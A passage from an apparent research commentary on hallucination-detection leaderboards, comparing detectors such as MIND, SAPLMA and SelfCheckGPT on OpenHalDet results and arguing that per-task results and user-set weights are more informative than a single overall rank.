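Such qualified results are still useful because many users know their setting fairly well, even though their texts will never match the benchmark exactly. Suppose a team summarises news with Llama 3.2 3B and has no labelled data. In OpenHalDet, MIND has the best overall average for that generator, but on news summaries it scores 0.594, while the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scores 0.700 and needs no labels. The news-summary result is the better guide for this team. It comes from only 200 summaries, so the team could label a few hundred of its own and compare the two detectors with a paired bootstrap.

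Some leads also persist when the setting changes. In Li and colleagues' results, SAPLMA and MIND take the top two places on tool use with all four generators, and both are among the top four overall with every generator. On Llama 3.3 70B, the top detector on each of the seven datasets tested is one of the four trained probes. These results support the fairly broad claim that someone who can read a model's hidden states and label some of its responses to the task at hand should start with a probe. The labels are needed because users have to train a probe afresh for each model.

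That pattern would be hard to find by reading separate papers, which is a strong argument for common leaderboards. They prevent developers from choosing the data, labels and baseline version that suit them. Shared code also lets outsiders find mistakes, and a small research group can add a method without paying to generate and label everything again.

The single overall rank is the least reliable part of a leaderboard. With Qwen3 8B, SAPLMA leads MIND by 0.757 to 0.742 in OpenHalDet's overall average, where 8 of the 17 scores come from question answering. If the eight tasks in the table of leaders count equally, MIND leads by 0.747 to 0.731. SAPLMA's overall lead depends on one dataset, HotpotQA, where it scores 0.953 and MIND scores 0.578. The published values suggest that this test set had only 64 possible pairs of a hallucinated and a correct response. Without it, MIND leads by 0.752 to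 0.745. Users could easily notice such reversals if a leaderboard let them leave out datasets and set their own weights.
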